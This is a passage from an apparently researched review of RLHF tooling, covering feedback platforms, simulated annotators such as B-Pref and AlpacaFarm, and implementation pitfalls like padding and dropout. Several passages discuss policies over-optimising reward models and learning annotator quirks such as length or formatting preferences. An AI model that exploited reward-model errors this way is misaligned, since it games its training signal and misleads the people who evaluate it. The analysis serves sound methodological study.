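The targets are the episodes, segments or single states that the judgment is about. The level shows whether the judgment is about particular behaviour ("instance") or a general feature, such as an object in the image. The information is an evaluation, an instruction or a description, and the metadata include the time and the participant's ID.

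Suppose participant 17 compares steps 200–399 of episode 12 with steps 600–799 of episode 31 and prefers the second clip. With rank 1 for the better clip, the record is:

$$\langle\,\{\text{ep. 12: 200–399},\ \text{ep. 31: 600–799}\},\ \text{instance},\ \text{ranks } (2,1),\ \{\text{user 17},\ \text{14:05}\}\,\rangle$$

The training code can read from this which clip the person chose and which they rejected, which is all the Bradley-Terry loss needs. The other kinds of feedback fill the same four parts differently.

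| Feedback | Example | Target | Information | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6 out of 10 | One episode | A score | Train the reward model to predict the score |
| Comparison | The second clip is better | Two segments | Ranks | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Correction | Go straight here instead of turning | One state | A better action | Treat the corrected behaviour as preferred to the original |
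| Demonstration | The person steers the agent to the goal | A new episode | The person's actions | Imitate it, or give it the highest reward |
| Description | The person brushes over a key | Part of an image | The marked region | Require a higher reward when the feature is present |

This format makes feedback easier to store and share, but researchers still have to work out how to learn from several kinds at once. A rating of 6 and a preference for the second clip have no common scale. Metz and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model on each kind and combining the models' outputs by averaging or voting, or training one model on a combined loss. They leave comparing these approaches to future research.

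The format is also specific to RLHF-Blender. Uni-RLHF, by Yuan and colleagues, defines its own standard, which covers comparisons and ratings. Instead of corrections and demonstrations, it lets people compare two clips on several attributes, draw boxes around important objects or mark the key moments in a clip. Comparisons should be the easiest feedback to move between platforms, since Uni-RLHF and Themis both record them as (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

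Less common kinds of feedback may deserve more use. When Yuan and colleagues gave a maze-solving agent a model of the key moments that people had marked, its score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in a medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in a large one. The gain in the large maze is much less certain, because the standard deviation over three runs there was 60.

### How useful the crowdworkers' labels were

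Uni-RLHF is the only one of the five platforms with a large published set of human labels. Yuan and colleagues collected the labels from about 100 paid crowdworkers, aged 18 to 45, who had no experience with reinforcement learning or robotics. The dataset covers 30 tasks and has about 62,000 pairs of clips, with 2,000 pairs for most tasks. It also covers more than 15 million steps, but a step is a single moment of simulated time, so there are far fewer human judgments than steps.

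Each worker received a description of the task, rules for judging it and five examples the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, workers also had to play for at least ten minutes. Yuan and colleagues report two rounds of filtering but describe only the one during collection. They mixed in some clips they had labelled themselves and discarded labels from work that fell below a set accuracy. They also looked for common mistakes as labels came in and rewrote the task descriptions to prevent them.

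To test this procedure, the researchers labelled 300 clips of a car turning left at a junction and had five crowdworkers label 100 each under three conditions. Accuracy improved when workers saw examples as well as the task description. Adding the filter raised it further, to 98%, but some of that gain is automatic because the filter removes work that doesn't match the researchers' labels.

The rules also left little room for personal preference. For the left turn, a car that finishes beats one that doesn't, a car that stays on the road without a collision beats one that leaves the road or collides, and otherwise the faster car wins. Workers may call it a tie if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. Annotators who compare summaries or chatbot answers have no such rules, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how well they would agree.

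Yuan and colleagues then used the labels to train policies. They replaced the rewards in existing datasets of recorded behaviour with a reward model's predictions and trained a policy on the result, without further interaction with the environment. They did the same with scripted labels, for which a program picked the clip with more reward under the environment's own reward function. They trained a third set of policies directly on that hand-written reward.

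| Tasks | Measure | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots (9 datasets) | Score, expert = 100 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (6 datasets) | Score, expert = 100 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robotic hand (9 datasets) | Score, expert = 100 | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3 scenarios) | Success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |
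| Boxing | Game score | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | Game score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | Game score | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | Game score | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | Game score | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The robot and driving results in this table come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), and the robot results use the simpler of two reward model designs. Human labels did slightly worse than scripted ones on all three groups of robot tasks and better on all five games, though in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is much smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The driving figure is an average, and the difference was large on the left turn, where policies succeeded 70% of the time with human labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues suspect that people notice things a simple reward function leaves out,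 but they did not test this.

The choice of training algorithm and reward model can change whether human or scripted labels give better results. With the TD3BC algorithm and the simpler reward model, scripted labels beat human labels by 74.8 to 51.9 on the walking, hopping and running robots. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward model with a transformer (the type of network behind language models), human labels won by 71.8 to 63.3. A group that had tried only one of these combinations could easily have published the opposite conclusion about whether human labels are worth paying for.

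A few of the published figures also need checking. With hand-written rewards, TD3BC and IQL have identical scores and standard deviations on all three datasets from one walking robot. In the test of sampling methods, two of the three scores for a maze task also appear in the main results for experiments with different settings.

All these scores use the environment's original reward. They show that people can follow written rules well enough for a reward model to recover an already programmed goal. The evidence is thinner for goals without a programmed reward. Yuan and colleagues trained a walking robot to do repeated front flips, using 200 human comparisons collected while the agent was learning. Their evidence for this is videos. They also trained a policy to move in a more or less humanlike way. Five people watched three clips each, and all five correctly picked the most humanlike one.

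### Feedback while the agent acts

In RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF, people judge recordings. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) presents a platform where participants watch the agent live and respond as it moves. They can click "positive" or "negative", move the mouse up and down a scale to give continuous feedback, or take control of the agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested CREW with Deep TAMER, an algorithm that uses people's feedback on actions instead of preference pairs. A network learns to predict this feedback, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted feedback. People take a moment to react, so the algorithm credits each click to actions taken shortly before it, between 0.2 and 1 second earlier in two of the three test games. A slow connection could therefore make the algorithm credit praise to the wrong action, a problem that doesn't arise when people compare recordings.

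Of the real-time platforms, CREW has had the largest test with human participants. Fifty people took part within a week, because the software can run many sessions at once, and each received $20 for about 40 minutes. The original Deep TAMER study had nine participants, and Zhang and colleagues say that most studies of people working with AI agents have had fewer than five.

The sessions began with six short cognitive tests, such as clicking when the screen changes colour, predicting where a moving ball will go and rotating shapes mentally. Participants then trained agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent in hide-and-seek. The 15 people with the best test scores trained better agents than the average participant, most clearly in the treasure game. Their bowling agents beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms by about ten points after the same training time,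 but human feedback gave no clear advantage in hide-and-seek.

People who were better at predicting the ball, rotating shapes or fitting them together trained better treasure hunters, and people with faster reflexes trained better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues left the sixth test out of this analysis because participants did equally well on it. With 15 remaining combinations of test and game, one of the four significant correlations could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues draw no general conclusion. But if the pattern holds up, a comparison of two algorithms could go wrong because one group of participants had better spatial skills. Researchers could check for this with a ten-minute test.

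CREW also includes simulated feedback for its more complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for finding bugs, because it relies on prior knowledge that researchers would not have for a new task.

### Recruitment, logging and explanations

Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025) designed *SHARPIE*, a web-based framework, for a wider range of experiments. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, the usual programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. It is meant to handle several people and several agents together, keep logs, run on a cloud server and connect to websites that recruit participants. They stress logging because repeating an experiment with people after losing the data is expensive and sometimes impossible.

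Aydın and colleagues list eight possible uses and say they will implement only some of them at first. In one, a dam's operators and residents of villages upstream and downstream have to agree on how much water an agent should release. They describe the software as under active development and report no experiment with real or simulated participants, so its design is still untested.

Themis, which Chouliaras and colleagues published in 2026, combines a training system with a website for crowdworkers and supports more than 200 environments. Researchers can decide when participants see each clip, how many answers one person may give and how many people judge each pair. Its main addition is an optional explanation beneath each clip, a second version that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the agent's decision. A participant who sees that an agent is ignoring an approaching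 enemy might judge its success differently.

Nobody has yet shown that these explanations improve labels in Themis. Chouliaras and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games with a simulated annotator that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the game's own reward, and sometimes better. Turning on the explanations made the experiments longer but didn't change the results, as expected, because the simulated annotator did not use them.

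According to the paper's conclusion, the platform was "tested with up to one thousand participants". These were scripted programs that logged in from two locations in the United States, played videos and submitted answers. The website ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a six-core processor, and its median response time stayed below 0.1 seconds at peak load. The test is useful evidence that the server can handle many users at once, but it didn't measure whether people would understand the task, pay attention or agree with each other.

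Server capacity is also a small part of the cost. Chouliaras and colleagues estimate that a cloud server suitable for 1,000 users costs less than $0.20 an hour. Paying 1,000 participants at CREW's rate would cost $20,000.

### Reuse and upkeep

A shared platform can save a research group weeks of work on video export, user accounts and databases. Published labels such as Uni-RLHF's can also save the cost of hiring annotators. Adding a dataset to Uni-RLHF requires three functions that load the data, sample clips and display them.

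These savings go almost entirely to researchers who study agents in simulators. None of Uni-RLHF's 30 tasks involves a language model, and Chouliaras and colleagues explicitly built Themis for other kinds of agents. Researchers who work on language models need to show participants prompts, long answers and often whole conversations. They can reuse ideas from these platforms, such as mixing in questions with known answers, but little of the code.

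Upkeep is another weakness. On the code page for RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues describe the platform as "still in preview mode" and warn that it may contain bugs or not run immediately on some systems. When they published the paper in 2023, they had not tested the platform in a large user study. The Uni-RLHF repository has two commits (recorded changes to the code) and no numbered release. Its list of planned work includes "Fix online training bug", so researchers who want to collect feedback during training, as in the front-flip experiment, will probably need to repair the code first.

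At least one outside developer, Thomas Frank, has modified Uni-RLHF. His copy adds a set of simulated kitchen tasks, fixes small faults and greatly expands the installation guide. According to the guide, the platform depends on Linux, two database systems and a particular version of a physics simulator, and needs a series of manual settings. Themis instead requires accounts with four outside companies for network access, logins, video storage and email. A change to any of these services could stop an experiment that worked a year earlier.

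Independent groups appear to have run few, if any, new studies with people on these platforms so far. Zhang and colleagues cite two projects connected with CREW, one on guiding several agents at once and one on a new training method, but both share authors with the original CREW paper. A group that adopts one of these platforms should therefore plan to maintain its own copy and run a small pilot with real participants before paying for a full study.

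## Replacing people with simulated annotators

A pilot with real participants costs money and takes time, so many researchers who compare RLHF methods instead use simulated annotators, which are programs or language models that supply preference labels in place of people. They produce labels immediately and without fatigue effects. But these labels are useful only if the method that performs best with them would also perform best with human labels, which researchers have assumed far more often than they have tested.

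### Scripted teachers

For agents in games and simulators, the usual simulated annotator is a scripted teacher, a program that picks the clip with more true reward. Uni-RLHF's scripted labels came from such a program. The agent never sees the true reward, but the researcher can use it to measure exactly how well the trained agent performs, without human judges.

People don't answer this reliably. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built scripted teachers that make deliberate errors. Their general formula for choosing between clips $c_1$ and $c_2$ is:

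$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\kappa\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\eta^{H-t}\,r_t^1-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\eta^{H-t}\,r_t^2\Big]\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $r_t^1$ and $r_t^2$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of each clip, and $\kappa$ is again how closely the choices follow the preferences. The weight $\eta$ makes the teacher short-sighted. At $\eta = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps before the end of the clip counts for 12% of its value. B-Pref has six standard teachers, a perfect one and five that each differ from it in a single way.

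| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the larger total |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the probabilities in the formula, at $\kappa = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum total |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight, at $\eta = 0.9$ |

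Lee and colleagues used these teachers to test two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One was the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, updated to use PPO. The other, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before any labels are collected and recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes. Both did fairly well when every label was correct and often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On the four-legged walking task, the skip and equal teachers produced better agents than the oracle did, so forcing a choice between two similar clips can produce a worse agent even when the choice is technically right.

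The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the size of the rewards. If the total rewards of two clips differ by 1, it picks the better clip 73% of the time, and if they differ by 10, it almost never errs. The same setting can therefore make the teacher error-prone in one environment and nearly perfect in another.

A more basic limit is that all six simulated teachers base their preferences on the reward function. Their errors don't depend on how late it is in the session, how the question was worded or what the video failed to show. None of them judges by regret, although the people in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments may have. Lee and colleagues accept that no single teacher may match real behaviour and suggest combining several kinds of error, but a combination would still omit these influences.

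### Where people and scripts disagree

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled clips themselves and compared their labels with a script's. The two often disagreed. In a maze, for example, the researchers could see that the agent was heading the right way, but the script's labels did not reflect this. Standard reward models did better with scripted labels than with human ones on some of the easier tasks, so a researcher who used only scripts would have overestimated how well those models work with human labels. The annotators were experts on the tasks, and hired annotators might disagree with a script for other reasons too.

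Scripted labels can also underestimate how well a method would do with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one combination of reward model and training algorithm did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. In their Uni-RLHF experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that some algorithms did better with scripted labels and others did better with human ones. No fixed correction can therefore turn a score from a scripted experiment into a prediction of how a method would do with human labels.

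Human preferences can differ considerably from those of a simulated annotator that follows a reward function. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a human annotator compared 1,000 pairs of a drone's attempts at a vertical loop. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with a carefully designed reward function on only 60.7% of pairs, not much better than chance. The policy trained on the human labels still flew the loop, both in simulation and on a real drone. Low agreement with a reward function therefore doesn't prove that the human labels are bad, because the function may be missing part of what makes a good loop.

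Scripted and human labels sometimes produce similar results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, although on one walking task the score drops from 108.1 to 90.8. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's error types, adapting all five to feedback on single clips.

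### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

No environment supplies a true reward for a chatbot's answer, so researchers usually use another language model to judge which answer is better. The most complete attempt to check this substitute is AlpacaFarm (2023). Dubois and colleagues ran the whole pipeline twice, once with simulated labels and once with human labels, and compared how the methods ranked.

To imitate a crowd, the simulator had 13 annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts had different formats and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to favour long or short answers. The simulator showed each pair of answers in random order, because the models tended to prefer whichever came first. It also reversed 25% of the choices, in the training labels only, to imitate people who would answer differently if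 asked again.

To collect human labels, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk on 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with them most. The median pay was $21 an hour. The researchers later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Dropping this worker was understandable, but it made the human benchmark slightly more like the simulator.

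The training and evaluation simulators had different prices. The last two rows of simulator costs below follow from the prices per 1,000 labels.

| Labels | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for training | $300 | $6 |
| 1,000 for evaluation | $300 | $12 |
| The whole training set of 10,000 pairs | $3,000 | $60 |
| Evaluating one model on 805 instructions | $242 | about $10 |

Training labels cost half as much because the software picks the winner at random for half of the pairs, without querying a model. A random pick differs from what the model would have chosen half the time, which gives the 25% noise rate.

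Without the added noise, the simulator agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs. A single person who was not among the three agreed with the majority on 66%. A training label matches the majority if the simulator was right and the software left its choice alone, or if the simulator was wrong and the software reversed it:

$$0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.575$$

So only 57.5% of the training labels matched the human majority. Given enough pairs, a reward model can still learn which answer the simulator prefers, because the reversals favour neither answer. If the simulator picks one answer 90% of the time without the noise, it still picks that answer 70% of the time with it.

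The noise pulls the scores closer together. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% probability that one response is preferred corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and a 70% probability to a difference of 0.85. The right KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores, and Dubois and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.002 for PPO with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones. A researcher who copied the simulator's value into a run on human labels would have used a penalty ten times too weak.

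### How well the rankings matched

Dubois and colleagues measured how often each model's answer beat Davinci003's. Besides PPO, they included two methods that use a reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on answers chosen this way.

| System | Win rate, simulated training and evaluation | Win rate, human training and evaluation |
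|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings of these six systems have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. They differ only in the order of the two SFT models. The better-known figure of 0.98 also includes models that Dubois and colleagues didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. For those models, the comparison tests only the simulator's judgments of finished answers, and GPT-4's advantage over a small model with no instruction training is easy to see.

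The SFT models don't use preference labels either, which leaves four methods that do. The simulator ranked all four correctly. A random order would be correct one time in 24, so this is decent evidence, though from a very small sample. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but Dubois and colleagues report no human result for DPO.

### Why a more consistent annotator misled

One of the GPT-4 prompts, used alone, matched the human majority on 68% of pairs, more often than the simulated crowd and slightly more often than a single person. Agreement with the majority is the usual test, and by that test it was the best annotator available, but Dubois and colleagues found that training with a single GPT-4 annotator led to wrong conclusions about the methods.

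With human labels, win rates first rose and then fell as training pushed up the reward model's score. The noisy simulator reproduced this over-optimisation. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although PPO won with human labels. A researcher using only GPT-4 would have trained for too long and recommended the wrong method.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found rates of 35% for people, 43% for the noisy simulator and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can learn such regular choices more accurately, which leaves fewer errors to exploit when best-of-1024 picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers. The same GPT-4 annotator also judged the finished models, so it would have counted any quirk the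 policy learned from its labels as quality.

Further tests with best-of-$n$ sampling showed that the reversed labels contributed more to over-optimisation than the variety of annotators did. Over-optimisation appeared with 25% and 35% of labels reversed but not with 0% or 17.5%. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced the effect. Since they tuned the simulator to show over-optimisation, the result doesn't confirm that people's errors amount to 25% random reversals. Real errors probably cluster on difficult pairs, whereas the simulator reversed obvious choices as often as close ones.

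To find out which labels produce the best model for people to use, they also trained policies with PPO on three kinds of labels and had people judge all the policies.

| Training labels | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated crowd | 43% |

Training with the noisy simulator ranked methods correctly but did not improve the policy. Training with GPT-4's labels improved the policy by six points but did not reveal over-optimisation. A company that wants a better chatbot should use the most accurate and consistent labels it can get. A researcher who wants to know how a method will cope with human labels needs a simulator that also makes human-like errors, and its agreement with people is not enough to show that it does.

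### Language models as annotators since 2025

AlpacaFarm's annotators are now several generations old. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. The models matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding ties. These rates aren't comparable with AlpacaFarm's 65%, because the two studies used different answers and annotators.

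Between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), OpenAI's models became much better at finding the right answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. GPT-4o matched 83.2% of the human choices, and GPT-5.4 matched 83.6%. On a different test, where one answer is objectively correct, they scored 66.7% and 81.2%. Disagreement among people may explain why agreement with human choices barely rose, since no annotator can reliably match choices on which people differ.

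The newer models also tend to give the same verdicts when a test is repeated. Among the 16 that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the average reliability across repeated runs on MT-Bench was 0.94, where 1 means identical verdicts. They set the models to choose the most probable output each time, as many researchers do, which encourages repetition. A single annotator of this kind probably resembles AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator more than its noisy crowd, and may hide over-optimisation in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

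#### Order, length and style

Bias towards whichever answer comes first has declined. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that language models from 2026 hardly ever change their verdict when the two answers are swapped. Smaller and cheaper models can still have this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time but favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points. Randomising the order, as in AlpacaFarm, stops the bias from favouring one method but turns it into noise in the labels.

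Lukassen and colleagues also tested annotator models that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. These cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models. All eight models changed verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Researchers who switch to these models to save money will need to check for such effects on their own task.

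Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length (at most 0.01 in all 21 models), although they used only one set of instructions. This is useful for anyone who wants a fair judge, but it may be a drawback when simulating people. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated crowd 64%, and Dubois and colleagues counted this match in the simulator's favour. If annotators still prefer long answers, a simulator without that preference won't show how a training method exploits it.

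Simulated annotators may favor formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five language models compared answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the study used only two human annotators and 30 pairs, but a policy trained on the models' labels would probably learn to use more formatting than readers want.

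Language models may also favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues noticed that their simulated annotators preferred answers from the model they were built on, and Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found the same tendency. This could distort a comparison if one method trains on text from the annotator's model and another doesn't. AlpacaFarm avoided the problem by giving all methods the same training data.

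#### Subjective tasks

Simulated annotators are hardest to justify where people legitimately disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 language models with people who sorted political texts into categories. On texts that people disagreed about, the models agreed with people much less and also disagreed more with each other. Disagreement among different models can therefore show roughly which items are contentious.

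It may still understate how contentious they are. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples, and the paper cites earlier studies in which people disagreed more often. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that the higher agreement between models can hide real differences of opinion on subjects such as hate speech. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study by Ni et al. (2026) in which language models generally struggled to predict where people would disagree.

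Human labels are not always a sound standard for these tasks either. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) compared human and LLM labels of evaluative language, meaning words that express praise, blame or feeling. Agreement was too low for either set of labels to train a reliable classifier. The human annotators were all non-native speakers of English, which may have contributed. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more generally that a language model's high agreement with people shows little when those people have no stable opinion on an item, because the model has only matched noise.

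#### Does AlpacaFarm's validation still hold?

It would be risky to assume that simulated annotators can replace people. Current models' individual judgments are good enough to make useful training labels, and in small tests they often pick the same winner as people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four language models favored a trained policy over its starting point on 63% of prompts and the starting point on 13%. The human majority vote favored the trained policy on 51% and the starting point on 9%, with far more ties.

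But this only tests the evaluation of finished models. AlpacaFarm's main claim was that methods rank in the same order when researchers retrain them on human labels, and no published study appears to have repeated that check with current models. The original study used one small starting model, simple requests with a single reply, and annotators much stronger than the policy. Dubois and colleagues point out that anyone training a state-of-the-art model has no stronger model to use as the annotator.

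### The case for simulation and the objection to it

The strongest argument for simulation is that it makes careful experiments affordable. Running B-Pref's two algorithms with six teachers on four tasks, ten times each, takes 480 training runs. At AlpacaFarm's prices, evaluating 100 versions of a model costs $24,200 with people and under $1,000 with the simulator. Without simulation, most groups would run fewer comparisons and repeat them less often, which introduces other errors.

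Simulation also gives researchers control. They can change only the annotators' error rate, or test two algorithms using annotators with the same preferences. A scripted teacher will still give the same answers in ten years. Language models are less dependable because companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues note. Saving all the labels lets others check an old experiment, but any new outputs would need labels from a model that may have changed.

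Simulated annotators save less time in some experiments on agents. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten minutes to label the clips for most of their tasks, and one to two hours for the rest. A group with a similar project has little reason to rely on simulated annotators alone.

The main objection to simulated annotators is that they can remove what the research is meant to study. A scripted teacher uses a known reward function in place of a goal that nobody can write down, and it makes only the errors the researcher thought of. Experiments on fatigue, wording or screen design need people, since a simulator can only reproduce effects that someone programmed or that a language model happens to imitate.

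*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Google DeepMind, introduces an algorithm that decides which pairs of answers to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched a standard method trained on 200,000. The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers in a pair, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to draw the choice at random.

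This simulator has some of the variability that AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator lacked, and it is much larger than the models in training, so its preferences are not trivial to learn. But the algorithm's reward model assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the simulator's choices follow it exactly. They all come from one consistent scale of quality, with no differences in taste between annotators. The same simulator then scored the trained policies. The tenfold saving is strong evidence that the algorithm learns efficiently from choices of this kind. It is unknown how much of that saving would remain with human annotators, or whether the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million choices would occur.

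More capable simulated annotators don't remove this objection and can strengthen it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies tests made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. Researchers normally ask people to check the intended answers. A language model that agrees with those answers more consistently than people do will not flag the items whose answers people would dispute.

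One compromise is to have people label only the pairs where their labels help most. In *RLTHF* (2025), labels from GPT-4o alone were 74.7% accurate on the conversations collected by Bai and colleagues and 78.8% accurate on summaries of Reddit posts. Having people annotate a selected 6–7% of the pairs raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.0%. This helps researchers who need good training labels cheaply. AlpacaFarm's design is safer for supporting a claim about how a method learns from people, because researchers develop and compare many versions in simulation, then train the few best ones again on human labels. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, one shared set of 10,000 human comparisons and the human evaluation of the four best versions would cost just under $4,000.

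## Implementation details and errors that pass between components

An RLHF run can go wrong even when the labels are good, because several programs must process them correctly in sequence. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early system in which a fault in any one part ruined the whole run, and its developers struggled to test parts separately. Such faults seldom produce an error message. Training curves may look normal, and the first symptom may appear in a component other than the faulty one.

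### Rebuilding OpenAI's summariser

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, and to write down every detail that someone else would need. They trained Pythia models, which are open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) for each size. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate, 0.000003, for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, which leaves less for others to tune. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the summaries from their best 6.9B policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

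Their list has 25 details. Some hardly matter. Padding the post on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005. Others are hard to find without the original code. Stiennon and colleagues' paper gives $1/(d+1)$ for the spread of the initial weights in the reward model's last layer, where $d$ is the width of the network, but their code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. For a network 2,048 units wide, the initial weights in the code are about 45 times larger than the paper implies.

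### Learning when to stop

The texts in a training batch must all be the same length, so training software fills the shorter ones with a padding token and leaves that token out of the loss. Many projects use the end-of-text token as padding. This can also leave the real end-of-text token at the end of a summary out of the loss, so the model may not learn when to stop.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
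|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Lost | my | keys | end | padding | padding |
| In the SFT loss if padding has its own token | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| In the SFT loss if the end token doubles as padding | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

In the last row, the software can't distinguish position 4 from positions 5 and 6, so it ignores all three. The model learns to write "Lost my keys" but not to stop there. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way often keep writing, so they gave padding its own token.

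The mistake also affects the reward. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but it is trained only on the number at the end token, which is the score. The other numbers mean little, and in Huang and colleagues' models they were almost always negative. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", the outputs were −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. The code finds the score by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the end token doubles as padding, the first padding token is the end token itself, so the policy receives 0.24 instead of 0.65.

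During PPO, the policy in this setup always generates 53 tokens, and the code discards everything after the first end token. A summary without an end token has no valid score, so the code assigns it a fixed score of −1. This gives every output a defined reward and discourages long summaries. Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and from older OpenAI code.

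Suppose, for illustration, that faulty SFT leaves the model with a 2% chance of stopping after each token. About 36% of its summaries would still be unfinished 50 tokens after they should have ended ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). Each unfinished summary would get a reward of −1 whether it was accurate or nonsense, so PPO would learn little from them except to stop sooner. The researcher would see slow progress in PPO, although the mistake was in how SFT handled padding.

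Whether −1 works as a penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. In OpenAI's older *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put −1 clearly below average. Huang and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0 but did not fix the spread. The SFT model's summary in the earlier Reddit example scored −3.42, so leaving out the end token would have raised its score to −1. Their trained policies still learned to end every summary, so the rule did no visible harm. If the SFT model often failed to stop, however, the same constant could reward it for rambling.

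### Dropout and the value model

Dropout, a common technique for reducing overfitting, randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass during training. The same weights then give slightly different probabilities each time, which distorts PPO's probability ratio.

Suppose the policy generates a token with probability 0.10, and the training code recalculates that probability before any update. The ratio of the two probabilities should be 1, but with dropout the second might be 0.13, which makes the ratio 1.3. If the token's advantage is positive and the clipping limit is 1.2, the token then contributes nothing to the update, although no weight has changed. The KL penalty should also be zero at the start of training, but dropout would make this token's log-probability appear to have changed by $\log(0.13/0.10) \approx 0.26$. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

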